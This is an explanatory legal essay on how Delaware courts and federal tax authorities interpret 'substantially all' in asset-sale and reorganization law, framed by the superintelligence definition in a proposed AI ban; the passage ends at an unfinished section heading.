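# How Courts and Agencies Read "Substantially All" and "Essentially All", and What That Implies for a Superintelligence Statute

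## What do "substantially all" and similar phrases ask a court to decide?

American statutes often attach a legal consequence to "substantially all" of something. A Delaware company's board needs a shareholder vote before it sells "all or substantially all" of the company's property and assets (Shukairy, 2006, *Megasubsidiaries and Asset Sales under Section 271*). Under federal tax law, the most common kinds of tax-free takeover keep that status only if the buyer acquires "substantially all" of the target company's properties (Wellen, 1993, *New Guidance Is Needed for the 'Substantially All' Rule*). In *Continental Can Company, Inc. v. Chicago Truck Drivers*, the federal appeals judge Easterbrook (1990) applied a pension law that spares some employers a large bill when "substantially all" of the contributions to a pension fund come from trucking firms. Other laws use "essentially all" or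 "virtually all". These phrases are near-universal quantifiers, which means they require nearly the whole of something but not every part of it. A judge or an agency official has to decide how much is enough.

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If a legislature copied that wording, courts would have to apply "essentially all", another phrase of this kind.

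### Why legislatures leave the amount open

A law that covers only "all" of something is easy to evade. If Delaware required a vote only for the sale of all a company's assets, a board could avoid the vote by selling every factory and keeping one delivery van. Delaware's legislature added "substantially all" to the statute in 1967. In *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.*, the Delaware judge Strine (2004) cited commentators who thought the change wrote down what lawyers already took "all" to mean, so that a company could not evade the law by keeping a little property its business did not need.

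It can still be hard to decide when the part left out is small enough to ignore. In *Auclair Transportation, Inc. v. Riley*, a New Hampshire case about unemployment insurance, a company wanted to inherit the low merit rating of a trucking business it had taken over. The law allowed this if the company had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of the business, but the old owner had kept a gasoline station worth about $4,200. The court called "substantially" an elastic word and said that a transfer need not reach 100% but, in the ordinary situation, cannot fall below 90%. It could not say as a matter of law that the station was too small to count, so it let the state official's refusal stand.

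A percentage would have avoided that sort of argument. Easterbrook asked why Congress had not enacted one, since "two thirds" or 85% is as easy to write as "substantially all". He suggested that an open phrase lets members of Congress "say different things to different interest groups".

A better reason not to fix a percentage is that it would tell people who want to avoid a law exactly how much they must hold back. With a line at 85%, a seller that keeps 16% of its assets is outside the law, even if it has plainly given up its business. Wellen, a tax lawyer, made a version of this argument about a scheme in which a company's owners sell its business to a second company they also own, dissolve the first, and take out the spare cash at the lower rate for capital gains. He thought precise guidance might be counterproductive there, because uncertainty probably deterred people from trying. But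 for takeovers between unrelated companies, he wanted rules that tell the parties both when they have satisfied the phrase and when they have not. Vagueness makes planning harder for people who aren't trying to avoid the law, and Delaware's judges have knowingly accepted this. Strine quoted an earlier decision that the state's case-by-case approach puts fairness in the individual dispute ahead of clear guidelines for the lawyers who plan transactions.

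### Base, measure and threshold

Anyone who applies a phrase like "substantially all" has to choose a base, a measure and a threshold, whether or not they state them. The base is the whole from which the share is taken, such as a company's assets or a pension fund's contributions. The measure is the unit used to calculate the share, such as market value, revenue, hours or number of items. The threshold is the smallest share that counts as "substantially all".

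Sometimes the statute's wording fixes the base. In *J. M. Turner Co. v. Commissioner* (1956), the U.S. Tax Court compared a tax provision covering "properties (other than cash)" with one covering simply "properties", and read the second to include cash. But the wording often leaves the base open, as in the New Hampshire case, where the old owner had also kept rental housing worth about $122,000, nearly thirty times the value of the gasoline station. The court assumed, without deciding, that the housing was an investment and not part of the business, so the dispute was only about the station.

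The choice of measure can change the answer just as much. Strine's case concerned the sale of the Telegraph newspaper group in Britain. In 2003 the group made up about 36% of its parent company's assets by book value and 49% of the parent's revenue. It made up 56 to 57% of the combined value of the parent's two main newspaper groups, based on the top bids for each and excluding everything else the parent owned.

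Disputes tend to look like arguments about the threshold even when the outcome depends on something else. In the pension case, trucking firms accounted for 61.6% of the fund and the court required 85%. Easterbrook thought the real obstacle was the rule for which contributions counted towards the share. Under the statute, only money from employers "primarily engaged" in trucking counted. Continental Can had paid into the fund on behalf of its truck drivers, but transport was not its main business, so none of its money counted. If Congress had counted contributions on behalf of employees who worked in trucking, the fund would have qualified even at the 85% threshold.

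### A factory, some cash and a debt

Suppose a firm has a factory worth $60, $40 in cash, and $30 of debt, and it sells the factory. Whether it has sold substantially all of its assets depends heavily on the base against which the sale is measured.

| Base | Size of the base | Value sold | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross assets (everything the firm owns, ignoring debts) | $100 | $60 | 60% |
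| Operating assets (what the firm uses to run its business) | $60 | $60 | 100% |
| Net assets (everything it owns, less debts), if the firm keeps the debts | $70 | $60 | about 86% |
| Net assets, if the buyer takes over the debts with the factory | $70 | $30 | about 43% |

With a threshold of 85%, the firm has sold substantially all of its assets on two of these lines but not on the other two, even though the factory is the same in all four.

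Paying debts before the sale can also change the percentage. Suppose the firm uses $30 of its cash to pay everything it owes a week before the sale. It now has a factory worth $60 and $10 in cash, so the factory has risen from 60% of gross assets to about 86%. Whoever applies the phrase must therefore also choose when to measure the base. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has a guideline for takeovers that uses two bases together. According to Wellen, the assets transferred should be at least 90% of the target's net assets and at least 70% of its gross assets, and most payments to shareholders that form part of the plan are added back to the base. If the firm had not paid its debts first, the factory would be about 86% of net assets and 60% of gross assets, and the sale would miss both figures.

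A party may also be tempted to count a liability only where it helps its case. In the Telegraph case, the shareholder demanding a vote pointed to a possible tax bill of $376 million, which would shrink what the company had left after the sale. Strine answered that a court that subtracted the bill from the value remaining after the sale would also have to subtract it from the value before the sale, and he did not accept that the bill changed the result.

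A court has decided a case very like the factory example. James Armour, Inc. owned construction equipment and rented it to a sister company owned by the same married couple. In 1959 it transferred the equipment, some furniture and its cars to the sister company and then dissolved. Those items made up about $629,000 of its $1.23 million or so in total assets, or 51%. The couple took the cash and the unpaid bills owed to James Armour, around $425,000, along with an office building and a storage shed, which they leased to the sister company. Atkins (1964), writing for the U.S. Tax Court in *James Armour, Inc., et al. v. Comm*, held that the sister company had acquired "substantially all" of the assets because it had ended up owning or having the use of everything essential to the business.

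That decision raises the question, separate from the three choices, of whether importance counts as well as size. A quantitative test measures the share involved, while a qualitative test assesses how important the part involved, or the part left out, is to the whole. Atkins relied on earlier rulings that treated "substantially all" as depending on the facts and circumstances of each case, with no fixed percentage. On that approach, 51% could be enough because the other 49% was either leased to the new owner or not needed. One could also describe this result as a choice of base, since the share rises towards 100% if only operating assets are counted. Delaware's courts consider both size and importance, but Strine doubted that the two are distinct. If size is measured by the cash that assets generate, the important assets already count for more.

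### How a court works towards an answer

If a statute defines its own phrase, the court applies the definition. Most statutes don't, so judges consider other evidence. *Statutory Interpretation*, a report by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, lists five kinds: the ordinary meaning of the words, the rest of the statute, presumptions about how legislatures write (called canons), the record of how the bill passed, and the way officials have put the law into practice. Judges also follow precedent, meaning earlier court decisions on the same point. They disagree about what the evidence should help them find. According to the Congressional Research Service, textualists look for what a reasonable English speaker would convey with the words, while purposivists look for what a reasonable legislator was trying to achieve.

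Courts usually consult dictionaries early. Strine looked up both words and concluded that a fair equivalent of "substantially all" is "essentially everything". That sets a rough but demanding threshold. Strine conceded that judges need some further test, because a dictionary cannot tell them whether to count sale value, revenue or income. It would also be a mistake to borrow the meaning of "substantial" on its own. In *Heft v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, the Fifth Circuit noted that it had earlier upheld a finding that 33% was "substantial", and described the word as relative because it may stand for different proportions in different settings.

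In the pension case, Continental Can closed its Chicago trucking operation in 1985 and left the pension fund, which demanded more than $700,000 for the company's share of the shortfall. The company argued that it was excused if just over half of the fund's contributions came from trucking companies. Judge Easterbrook thought "substantially all" sounded like "less than all, but not much less". He also found that tax regulations routinely set the threshold for the phrase at 85% or more.

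Representative Thompson told the House before it voted on the bill that the phrase meant at least 85%, as in tax law. Senator Durenberger inserted a statement into the record that a majority would be enough, but only after both chambers had agreed to the wording. He gave the figure of 50.1% nearly two months after the president had signed the bill. Easterbrook gave the senator's view no weight, because other legislators could not have relied on a meaning that nobody had told them about.

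Continental Can's best argument was that Congress surely did not mean to write an exemption for almost nobody. A government study had looked at nine trucking plans and found only one that had determined it met the 85% line. Easterbrook replied that Congress had wanted both to spare the trucking industry and to make departing employers pay, and that naming either goal does not show how far Congress meant to pursue it. If the exemption turned out narrower than its sponsors had hoped, Congress could change it. Judge Flaum agreed with the result but thought most of this analysis unnecessary. He wrote that whatever number "substantially all" stands for, it is not a bare majority. His approach leaves the threshold open, and courts can often decide a case without setting one.

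### Whose percentage is it?

The percentages in these disputes come from texts with different legal force. A statute is a law that the legislature enacts. A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a statute, such as the Treasury rules that set "substantially all" at 85% for a tax on tyres and for the income that charitable foundations must distribute. The IRS guideline of 90% and 70% has less legal force than a regulation. The IRS will give a company that meets it a favourable ruling in advance. A company that falls short loses that assurance but may still win in court, so the guideline works as a safe harbour. A court decision settles one dispute and, as precedent, guides or binds later judges. These sources can produce very different figures for the same words. The guideline, issued in 1977, covers the same tax provision that the court in Atkins had found satisfied thirteen years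 earlier by a direct transfer of 51%.

Courts presume that a term usually keeps one meaning within a single statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025). The presumption is much weaker across statutes. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that dictionary definitions alone do not settle a term's meaning and that identical language can mean different things in different laws. Easterbrook applied the 85% figure from tax law to pension law, but he had Thompson's statement to the House to support doing so. Even within the tax code, Wellen urged judges to be careful about applying decisions like Atkins's, which dealt with owners moving a business between their own companies, to a takeover between strangers.

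## How do Delaware courts decide whether a company is selling substantially all of its assets?

A Delaware company's board of directors runs the business and can sell most of what the company owns without asking the shareholders. But under the Delaware Code's *§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, the board may sell, lease or exchange "all or substantially all" of the company's property and assets only if the holders of a majority of its voting stock approve, at a meeting with at least 20 days' notice. The majority is of all the shares entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

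The section partly defines what counts as the company's assets. It includes goodwill (the value of a company's name, reputation and customers) and the assets of the company's wholly owned subsidiaries. It does not mention debts, and it gives no measure or threshold for "substantially all".

The decision is easy when a company sells everything it owns. ATP Marin, a Delaware company, owned three yachts and nothing else. In August 2016 its only director signed them over to a company formed a day earlier, for $100 each plus 80% of the charter income from later years. A Turkish holding company owned 97% of ATP Marin, but nobody told the trustees whom a criminal court in Ankara had put in charge of the holding company about the sale. In *ATP Marin, Inc. v. Sentinel Global Partners USA, Inc*, the Delaware judge David (2026) held that the transfer violated section 271 and cancelled it.

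Most disputes involve companies that keep some of their assets, and in those cases the section's history matters. The section was originally meant to make sales easier by letting a majority of shareholders approve them. Under the older judge-made rule, directors could not sell a company's whole business unless every shareholder agreed, so one objector could block a deal, as Valihura recounted for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc* (2022).

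The commentators whom Strine cited believed that the words "substantially all", added in 1967, only confirmed the old understanding of which sales need a shareholder vote. Ernest Folk, a law professor who reported to the committee revising the code, observed that courts before then had not required a vote for the sale of a company's "principal asset". If the commentators were right, a company can sell its most valuable asset without a vote, provided that enough remains.

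### The two-part test

The leading test comes from a case that a judge decided in seventeen days. Signal Companies started in the oil business in 1922 and later bought an aerospace company and Mack Trucks. In December 1973 its board agreed, without a shareholder vote, to sell its oil subsidiary to Burmah Oil for more than $480 million. A shareholder from a group that owned 12% of the stock sued on December 24. He asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the sale until a trial. To get one, he had to show that he would probably win at trial.

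In *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (1974), the Delaware judge Quillen held that section 271 probably did not apply. He wrote that a board needs a shareholder vote if the assets are "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's "existence and purpose". The first condition is quantitative and the second qualitative. An unusual sale does not meet the second condition unless it also "strike[s] at the heart" of the company, since the question of section 271 only arises when a sale is unusual. Courts in some other states required a vote whenever a company sold an important, independent part of its business. Quillen refused to follow them because Delaware's statute had no such wording.

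The oil subsidiary was far from substantially all of Signal's assets. It made up 26% of total assets and 41% of net assets, and brought in about 15% of revenue and earnings. The shareholder's expert valued the oil properties at $761 million, roughly double the subsidiary's assets on Signal's books. Quillen found that even at that value, oil would be less than half of everything Signal owned.

Quillen then considered the character of the sale. Oil was Signal's original business, and the company's founding document still listed it first. But Signal had become a conglomerate that bought and sold whole businesses, and it had disposed of more than $200 million of refining and marketing assets in the previous five years. Quillen thought such deals had become part of its ordinary business.

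He admitted that this reasoning weakens Section 271, because a company with several businesses can sell one without a vote as long as it keeps other substantial ones. His answer was that Signal's shareholders had had years to object as the company diversified, whereas shareholders get no such chance when a company sells its only business in a single deal. The distinction is fair, but it relies on shareholders noticing where the company is heading, and Section 271 gives them a vote only on sales, not on purchases.

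### When 51% was enough and 85% was not

Later judges accepted Quillen's test, but the Delaware lawyers Morton and Reilly (2004), in *Stockholder Voting and Subsidiary Asset Sales After Hollinger*, found that it had produced uneven results.

*Katz v. Bregman* (1981) involved the lowest percentages for which a shareholder vote was required. A maker of steel drums planned to sell its Canadian operations, which made up 51% of its assets, 44.9% of its sales and 52.4% of its pre-tax operating income. Chancellor Marvel held that the shareholders had to approve the sale. The Canadian operations were the profitable part of the company, having made $3.5 million and $5.3 million in the two most recent years, while the American operations lost $344,000 and $4.5 million. The company also planned to start making plastic drums, which Marvel considered a radical departure from its successful steel-drum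 business.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result on a much larger share of assets. A charitable foundation exchanged 85% of its assets, all of them investment securities, for other securities of similar value. The court held that the foundation's members (it had no shareholders) did not have to approve the exchange. As Morton and Reilly explain, the foundation's business was to hold investments and pass the profits to charities, and it was still doing that after the exchange.

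These two results are hard to reconcile with the words of the statute, since 85% is a much more natural meaning of "substantially all" than 51%. Quillen joined the two parts of his test with "and", so a sale has to satisfy both. *Oberly* fits the test, because the exchange was large but changed nothing important. *Katz* fits only if half of a company can be "quantitatively vital". Perhaps it can, if "vital" means the part that the company cannot do without, but then the quantitative test measures importance as well as size.

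In *Thorpe v. CERBCO* the share was higher, and the result is easier to accept. CERBCO was a holding company with stakes in three businesses. Its stake in one of them, which repaired underground pipes, made up 68% of its assets at market value and was its main source of income. Judge Allen found that selling the stake would have required a shareholder vote, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1996. The sale would have left CERBCO with a good deal of cash, a former defence contractor that was about to close, and a photocopier business that barely made a profit.

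*Winston v. Mandor* (1997) is only limited authority for treating 60% of a company's net assets as substantially all of its assets. The dispute was over a contract that let holders of preferred shares convert them into another security if the company disposed of substantially all of its assets, and the court used the section 271 decisions to interpret that phrase. The shareholder alleged that the company had sold 60% of its net assets, that these were its only income-producing assets, and that its main business had changed from owning property to owning property-related securities. The court decided only that the claim could go ahead if those allegations were true.

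In two other cases the parties disagreed about which measure to use. In a 1964 dispute about a loan agreement, a company called B.S.F. argued that the stock it had sold was only 47.4% of its consolidated assets. The court used the stock's actual value and put it at 75% or more of the total. In *Bacine v. Scharffenberger*, three subsidiaries of City Investing accounted for no more than 13% of its assets, 29% of its revenue and 35% of its operating income. The shareholders who wanted a vote pointed instead to net income, because the three had historically contributed more than half of it, and all of it in the latest quarter. The judge still required no vote, partly because City could have continued as a viable company without them.

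### The Telegraph and the Sun-Times

Strine examined the test most fully in the Telegraph case in 2004. Hollinger International owned the Telegraph newspapers in Britain, the *Chicago Sun-Times*, and a group of community papers around Chicago. Its independent directors agreed to sell the Telegraph Group to the Barclay brothers for $1.2 billion. The shareholder that sued, a company controlled by the newspaper owner Conrad Black, held only 18% of Hollinger International's equity but 68% of the votes, so a shareholder vote would have given Black a veto.

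Hollinger International first argued that section 271 did not apply because the Telegraph belonged to a British subsidiary six levels down. Strine worried that accepting this argument would make the stockholder vote easy to avoid, since most public companies hold their businesses through subsidiaries. He left the point undecided, but the statute now settles it by counting the assets of wholly owned subsidiaries.

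Strine began with the statute's text, warning that judges who start from earlier decisions risk replacing the legislature's preferences with their own. He read "substantially all" as "essentially everything" and treated Quillen's test as a way to apply the statute's words, not to replace them. On that view, assets must be more than large or valuable to be "quantitatively vital". Morton and Reilly took the decision to imply a higher threshold than the earlier cases had suggested.

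The best bids were $1.2 billion for the Telegraph Group and $950 million for the Chicago Group. The Telegraph Group made up less than 60% of the company by those bids, by revenue and by book value (the value in the company's accounts). Strine considered EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) more important. Investors use it as a rough guide to the cash a business produces. In 2003, EBITDA was $57.4 million for the Telegraph Group and $79.5 million for the Chicago Group.

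Those EBITDA percentages can also mislead, because the company's other operations were losing money, which shrank the total. In 2001 the Telegraph Group accounted for 85.3% of the company's EBITDA and the Chicago Group for 80.1%, so either figure alone might have suggested that one group was nearly the whole company. Strine also compared only the two groups, and the Telegraph's share of their combined EBITDA was 51.6% in 2001 and 41.9% in 2003.

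Other evidence in the record also hurt Black's company. When it had tried to sell itself to the Barclays earlier that year, two investment banks had advised its board that the Chicago Group was worth more than the Telegraph. In April, the company had told a federal court in Illinois that a sale of either the *Sun-Times* or the Telegraph would probably not need a vote.

Black's company focused mostly on the qualitative half of the test. It argued that the Telegraph was one of the world's most respected newspapers, that its owner could "have dinner with the Queen", and that without it the seller's flagship would be the second paper in Chicago. Strine replied that section 271 protects people who invest money, and that they do not buy shares so that the manager can meet royalty. If the Telegraph's prestige had economic value, the $1.2 billion price already included it, so a court that added prestige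 as a separate factor would count it twice.

Strine also asked what investors in this company could reasonably have expected. Hollinger International did not own the Telegraph when it went public, and it had bought and sold newspapers constantly since. In 2000 it sold most of its Canadian papers for over $2 billion. The Canadian division had been bringing in more than half of the company's revenue and EBITDA. Hollinger International held no shareholder vote on that sale, and Black's company never asked for one.

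All this supported Strine's doubt that size and importance are distinct. His view is convincing for a sale that is too small, like the Telegraph's. It does not explain *Oberly*, where the exchange was plainly large enough and a vote was unnecessary only because of the exchange's lack of effect on the foundation. A qualitative test can also detect changes that the price doesn't show. A company that sells its only business for a fair price is worth the same the next day, but its shareholders are now invested in cash instead of a business. Strine left some room for this when he said that the qualitative half of the test concerns, at most, whether shareholders end up with an economically different investment.

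Strine observed that whenever courts had required a vote, there had been serious doubt about whether the rest of the company could survive, mostly because it was not profitable. Hollinger International, by contrast, would keep the profitable Chicago Group and several other papers. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state company laws, uses a similar test and adds a safe harbour at 25%.

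Strine also noted that the Telegraph and Chicago groups were about equally important. If selling one was a sale of substantially all the assets, selling the other would have been too, and "substantially all" would mean "approximately half". He refused the injunction.

### Mandiant sells FireEye

In 2023, in *Altieri v. Alexy*, Chancellor McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery relied on Strine's decision to dismiss a similar claim before trial. The cybersecurity company Mandiant had combined with FireEye ten years earlier. FireEye's products detected and prevented attacks, while Mandiant's original business helped customers respond to them. In June 2021 Mandiant sold the FireEye business for $1.2 billion without a shareholder vote, and its share price fell 17.62% on the news. A shareholder sued to have the sale declared void.

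The shareholder's best figures were for revenue. FireEye had brought in 62% of Mandiant's revenue in 2019 and 57% in 2020, although the board expected its share to fall to 42% by 2023. McCormick looked mainly at assets. The sale price was about 38% of the total assets in Mandiant's accounts, which she held was too little to count as "substantially all". The company had offered a figure of 23%, based on its stock-market value, but she declined to use it, partly because the web link to the supporting evidence no longer worked.

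The 38% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is a market price divided by a total from the company's accounts, and the two may value the same things differently. McCormick also compared it with the 60% in *Winston* as if both were shares of net assets, but she had calculated hers from total assets. FireEye's share of net assets could have been larger. These problems don't show that her result was wrong, because only a very different base would turn 38% into "essentially everything", the meaning she took from Strine.

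On the qualitative half of the test, McCormick reasoned that Mandiant was a cybersecurity company both before and after the sale. The shareholder had compared the sale with the one in *Katz*, but she saw no similar break with the company's historic business. She added that Mandiant had revenue of about $122 million in the quarter after the sale. That figure doesn't show that the remaining business was profitable, but she also noted that the shareholder had alleged nothing to suggest it could not earn income.

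*What Constitutes a Sale of "All or Substantially All" of a Company's Assets*, by the lawyers Weinstein, Banks and Tannenbaum, points out that much depends on how a company's business is described. Mandiant's move from detecting and preventing attacks to responding to them could be called a radical change, while the company in *Katz* could be described as one that made drums before its sale and would still make them afterward. The lawyers thought either case could have come out the other way on that basis. The two companies differed more clearly in what they kept. The drum maker's remaining operations had lost money for two years running, whereas Mandiant returned to work it had done since 2004.

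Other recent disputes have been about which kinds of transaction section 271 covers, rather than how much of a company's assets must be sold to trigger it. Stream TV, a developer of glasses-free 3D screens, defaulted on its loans and agreed to hand all its assets to a company that its secured lenders had set up. Its charter, the company's founding document, required a vote by one class of shareholders before any disposal of "all or substantially all" of the assets, and Valihura enforced that requirement in 2022. A 2023 amendment to the Delaware Code now excuses the shareholder vote required by section 271 when a secured lender sells the property that secures its loan. It also excuses the vote for some sales that a board arranges instead, if the property is worth no more than the debt that the sale removes.

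In *Glean Tech Fund II LP v. McIntosh* (Fioravanti, 2025), a storage company defaulted on a $20 million loan. The lender foreclosed on all of the company's operating assets and sold them at auction to the only bidder, the company's largest shareholder. Two minority investors argued that the shareholders should have had a vote on the sale. Fioravanti dismissed the claim. Neither he nor David, in the yacht case, had to choose a threshold for "substantially all".

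### Comparing the decisions

| Case | Share of assets | Share of revenue | Share of profit or income | Vote needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gimbel* | 26% of total assets, 41% of net assets | about 15% | about 15% of earnings | No |
| *Katz* | 51% | 44.9% | 52.4% of pre-tax operating income | Yes |
| *Bacine* | up to 13% | up to 29% | up to 35% of operating income | No |
| *Oberly* | 85% | not reported | not reported | No |
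| *Thorpe* | 68% | not reported | main source of income | Yes |
| *Winston* | 60% of net assets (alleged) | not reported | only source of income (alleged) | Claim could proceed |
| *Hollinger* | 35.7% by book value, 56–57% of the two main groups by bids | 49.0% | 57.4% of EBITDA | No |
| *Altieri* (Mandiant) | about 38% | 62% in 2019, 57% in 2020 | not reported | No |

No column in the table separates the sales that needed a vote from those that did not. The sale of the Canadian drum business in *Katz* needed a vote at 51% of assets, while the sale in *Oberly* did not at 85%. The FireEye and Telegraph sales also needed no vote, although FireEye's share of revenue was higher than the drum business's, and the Telegraph's share of EBITDA was higher than the drum business's share of operating income.

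The condition of the remaining business explains the results better. The companies in *Katz* and *Thorpe* would have kept operations that were losing money, closing or barely profitable, and the shareholder in *Winston* alleged something similar. Signal, City Investing and Hollinger International kept substantial businesses, and Mandiant still had a working one. The foundation in *Oberly* kept a portfolio as good as the one it had given up. The pattern rests on only eight decisions, and judges may have described the remaining business more favourably once they had decided no vote was necessary. But it gives a board something more definite to check than whether a sale strikes at the heart of the company.

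It also shifts the question from how much the company is selling, which is the statutory test, to whether the remaining business is viable. A company can sell 90% of its assets and keep a small business that makes a steady profit. If viability were all that mattered, that sale would not need a vote. *Hollinger* did not raise this problem, because the Chicago Group was almost as large as the Telegraph. A court faced with the 90% sale would have to decide whether keeping a viable business is enough to avoid a vote when the company has, on any ordinary reading, sold nearly everything.

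### Is judging each sale on its facts worth the uncertainty?

The best argument for Delaware's approach is that any fixed percentage would produce bad results in some cases. With a line at 85% of assets, the shareholders in *Katz* would have had no say in the sale of the operations that kept the company profitable, and the foundation's members in *Oberly* would have had to approve a change of investments that left its work unchanged. Relying on a single measure would also produce bad results, because a measure like revenue is sensible for comparing two newspaper groups but of little use for a foundation that holds securities.

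This flexibility makes sales harder for companies and their lawyers to plan. Weinstein and colleagues report that practitioners generally find the decisions somewhat inconsistent and unpredictable. A 2023 post on DealLawyers.com, *Del. Chancery Addresses "Substantially All" Issue in Asset Deal Challenge*, complains of "a great deal of play in this standard". If a board wrongly skips the vote, a court may cancel the sale, as happened with the yachts. But holding an unnecessary vote to be safe may let a large shareholder block the sale for its own reasons. Shukairy, writing about sales through subsidiaries, argued that doubt over who must vote discourages worthwhile sales and encourages lawsuits.

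Another objection is that judges have drifted from the text. Delaware courts say they read company law especially literally, because companies and their lawyers plan around its exact words. Allen, the judge in *Thorpe*, wrote in another case that people who satisfy a statute's literal demands should not have to guess at some broader restriction. *Katz* is hard to defend by that standard, because few people would call 51% of something substantially all of it. Strine called the case a striking departure from the statute's language. *Oberly* departs from the text in the opposite direction, because the foundation exchanged 85% of its assets and the statute covers exchanges as well as sales.

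Strine kept the two-part test but treated it as a way to apply the words "substantially all". That seems the better approach because it leaves room for the facts of each company and removes most of the doubt for a company that sells one of two healthy businesses of similar size. It would also make *Katz* a rare exception. Strine noted that no other decision had treated a sale of less than 60% of a company's value as a sale of substantially all its assets.

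But shareholders can still cite *Katz*. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery explained why Mandiant's sale was different, but it did not say that *Katz* was wrong. That ruling and Strine's both come from a trial court, and the Delaware Supreme Court has approved Quillen's test without fixing a percentage. A company that sells half its assets and keeps only a loss-making business would therefore be taking a serious risk by skipping a shareholder vote.

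## When has a company transferred substantially all of its property for tax purposes?

The words "substantially all" determine whether shareholders get a vote in Delaware, and they can also determine whether anyone owes federal tax when one company takes over another. Companies and shareholders normally owe tax on the gain when they exchange property or shares for something worth more than they paid. Suppose an investor paid $10 for a share in a small company, and a larger company takes over the business and gives her $100 worth of its own shares in return. She has gained $90, but she has received no cash and still owns part of the business through the larger company. If the takeover is a "reorganization", she owes no tax until she sells the new shares. Lawyers call this "tax-free", although the tax is only postponed.

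The Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions relating to corporate reorganizations* include ordinary mergers, in which one company absorbs another under state law. They also include deals in which one company acquires "substantially all of the properties" of another and pays with its own voting stock. As the IRS explained in *Rev. Rul. 88-48* (1988), Congress wanted to include deals that are mergers in effect but don't meet the formal requirements, and to exclude deals that divide a company. A company that transfers one business and keeps another has divided itself, and the Code has separate tests for divisions.

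Congress set no percentage for "substantially all" here, although it set one for a related rule a few lines later. A buyer may pay partly in cash if it uses voting stock to acquire at least 80% of the target's property by market value. The 80% limits how much of the price can be cash. It does not define "substantially all", because the buyer must still acquire "substantially all" of the property.

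### What companies could keep in the early cases

The tax acts of the 1920s already used the phrase "substantially all". In the early disputes, a company had usually kept some of its property and still wanted the deal to be tax-free.

In *Arctic Ice Machine Co. v. Commissioner* (1931), the Board of Tax Appeals, the forerunner of the U.S. Tax Court, held that 68% of a company's assets was not "substantially all" of them. Arctic, which made refrigerating machinery, signed a bill of sale in July 1927 that transferred everything it owned to the York Manufacturing Company. On the same day, York assigned back $849,464.70 of unpaid customer bills, about 32% of Arctic's assets. As customers paid, the money went to Arctic's shareholders. The Board read the two documents together, so it counted only the remaining 68% as transferred. It noted that it had repeatedly found 68% of a company's stock too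 little under a tax provision on affiliated companies. That is weak support, because a threshold for stock may not suit assets.

Five years later, in *Smith v. Commissioner* (1936), the Board of Tax Appeals accepted a share that was barely higher. The Smith Company transferred assets with a book value of $133,374 to the Shaver Company, which ran the two firms' steamship lines as one business. Smith kept $52,083, mostly cash and unpaid customer bills, to cover debts of $45,957. The IRS argued that "substantially all" refers to gross assets and that 71% of them was too little. The Board disagreed, refusing to apply "any particular percentage" and looking at the facts and circumstances. Smith had kept the assets only to pay its debts, and it paid them within the year. At most about $6,000 would remain after the debts were paid, which the Board thought a fair margin in case some customers did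 not pay.

The Board contrasted this with *David Gross*, in which it had held that 80% was not enough. The company in that case kept $236,394 against debts of only $57,506, so it had nearly $180,000 left after paying them. The two results make sense as shares of net assets, though they look odd as shares of gross assets. On the Board's figures, Smith transferred about 96% of its net assets and the company in *Gross* about 81%.

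The Board did not adopt net assets as the base. A company with $1,000,000 in assets and $900,000 in debts has net assets of $100,000. By that measure, transferring $100,000 of property would count as transferring 100%, even though the company kept $900,000 of its assets. The Board thought Congress might well not have meant to include such a deal.

The federal appeals courts disagreed about whether cash and unpaid bills belonged in the base. Western Industries, a California alcohol producer, sold its plant, stock of materials, patents and goodwill. It kept nearly $200,000 in cash, some notes and unpaid bills, and a ranch it had bought for a retired employee with tuberculosis. In *Western Industries Co. v. Helvering* (1936), the D.C. Circuit held that the company had transferred substantially all of its property. The court described the ranch as the only property the company had kept, "as distinguished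 from money". Based on figures the Board reported in *Smith*, the company had transferred about 61% of its assets at book value, or 79% if the assets it sold are valued at their sale price.

The Pillar Rock Packing Company, which owned a fish cannery in Washington State, made a similar argument a year later. It had sold everything except $45,294.52 that a partnership owed it, and it argued that "properties" meant physical operating properties. In *Pillar Rock Packing Co. v. Commissioner* (1937), the Ninth Circuit held that "properties" is a comprehensive word that includes money owed to a company, and that Congress would have narrowed it if it had wanted to. The company had transferred 57% of its property by cost and 68% by the price received. Judge Haney wrote that when the statute says "substantially all", "it means what it says", and that even 68% fell short.

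In the last of these cases, *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. First Nat. Bank* (1939), a gasoline distributor called the Independent Oil Company transferred its business to a new company. It kept about $575,000 of stocks, bonds, mortgages and other investments, which it then distributed to its shareholders. The Third Circuit held that the 86% of its property it had transferred was "substantially all", because it included everything essential to distributing gasoline. That percentage included goodwill valued at $2,000,000, and would have been about 72% without it. The taxpayers still lost the appeal, because the court found that the oil company behind the deal was not a party to the reorganization.

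### The nature, purpose and amount of what stays behind

In *Rev. Rul. 57-518* (1957), the IRS drew on *Smith* to answer a steel fabricator's question about a planned takeover. The fabricator would transfer its plant and equipment and 97% of its inventory. It would keep its cash, accounts receivable, notes and the other 3% of its inventory, together worth about as much as its debts, and then pay the debts and close. The IRS ruled that this was a transfer of substantially all the properties. It said the answer depends on the facts and circumstances, including the nature of the property kept, the purpose of keeping it, and its amount.

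The ruling distinguished a 1927 deal in which a company transferred about three-quarters of its properties and failed the test. Most of what the company kept seemed to be operating assets, and it did not seem to be keeping them to pay debts. It may have meant to stay in business or to sell the rest to someone else. A seller that keeps a quarter of its machines is therefore more likely to fail the test than one that keeps a quarter of its assets in cash and pays its creditors with it.

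These factors organise the earlier cases well, but the ruling gives no way to weigh them against each other. In the gasoline case, the nature of what the company kept favoured the taxpayers, because the investments were unrelated to the business, but the purpose of keeping them did not, because they went to the shareholders and not to creditors.

### Ninety percent of net assets and seventy percent of gross

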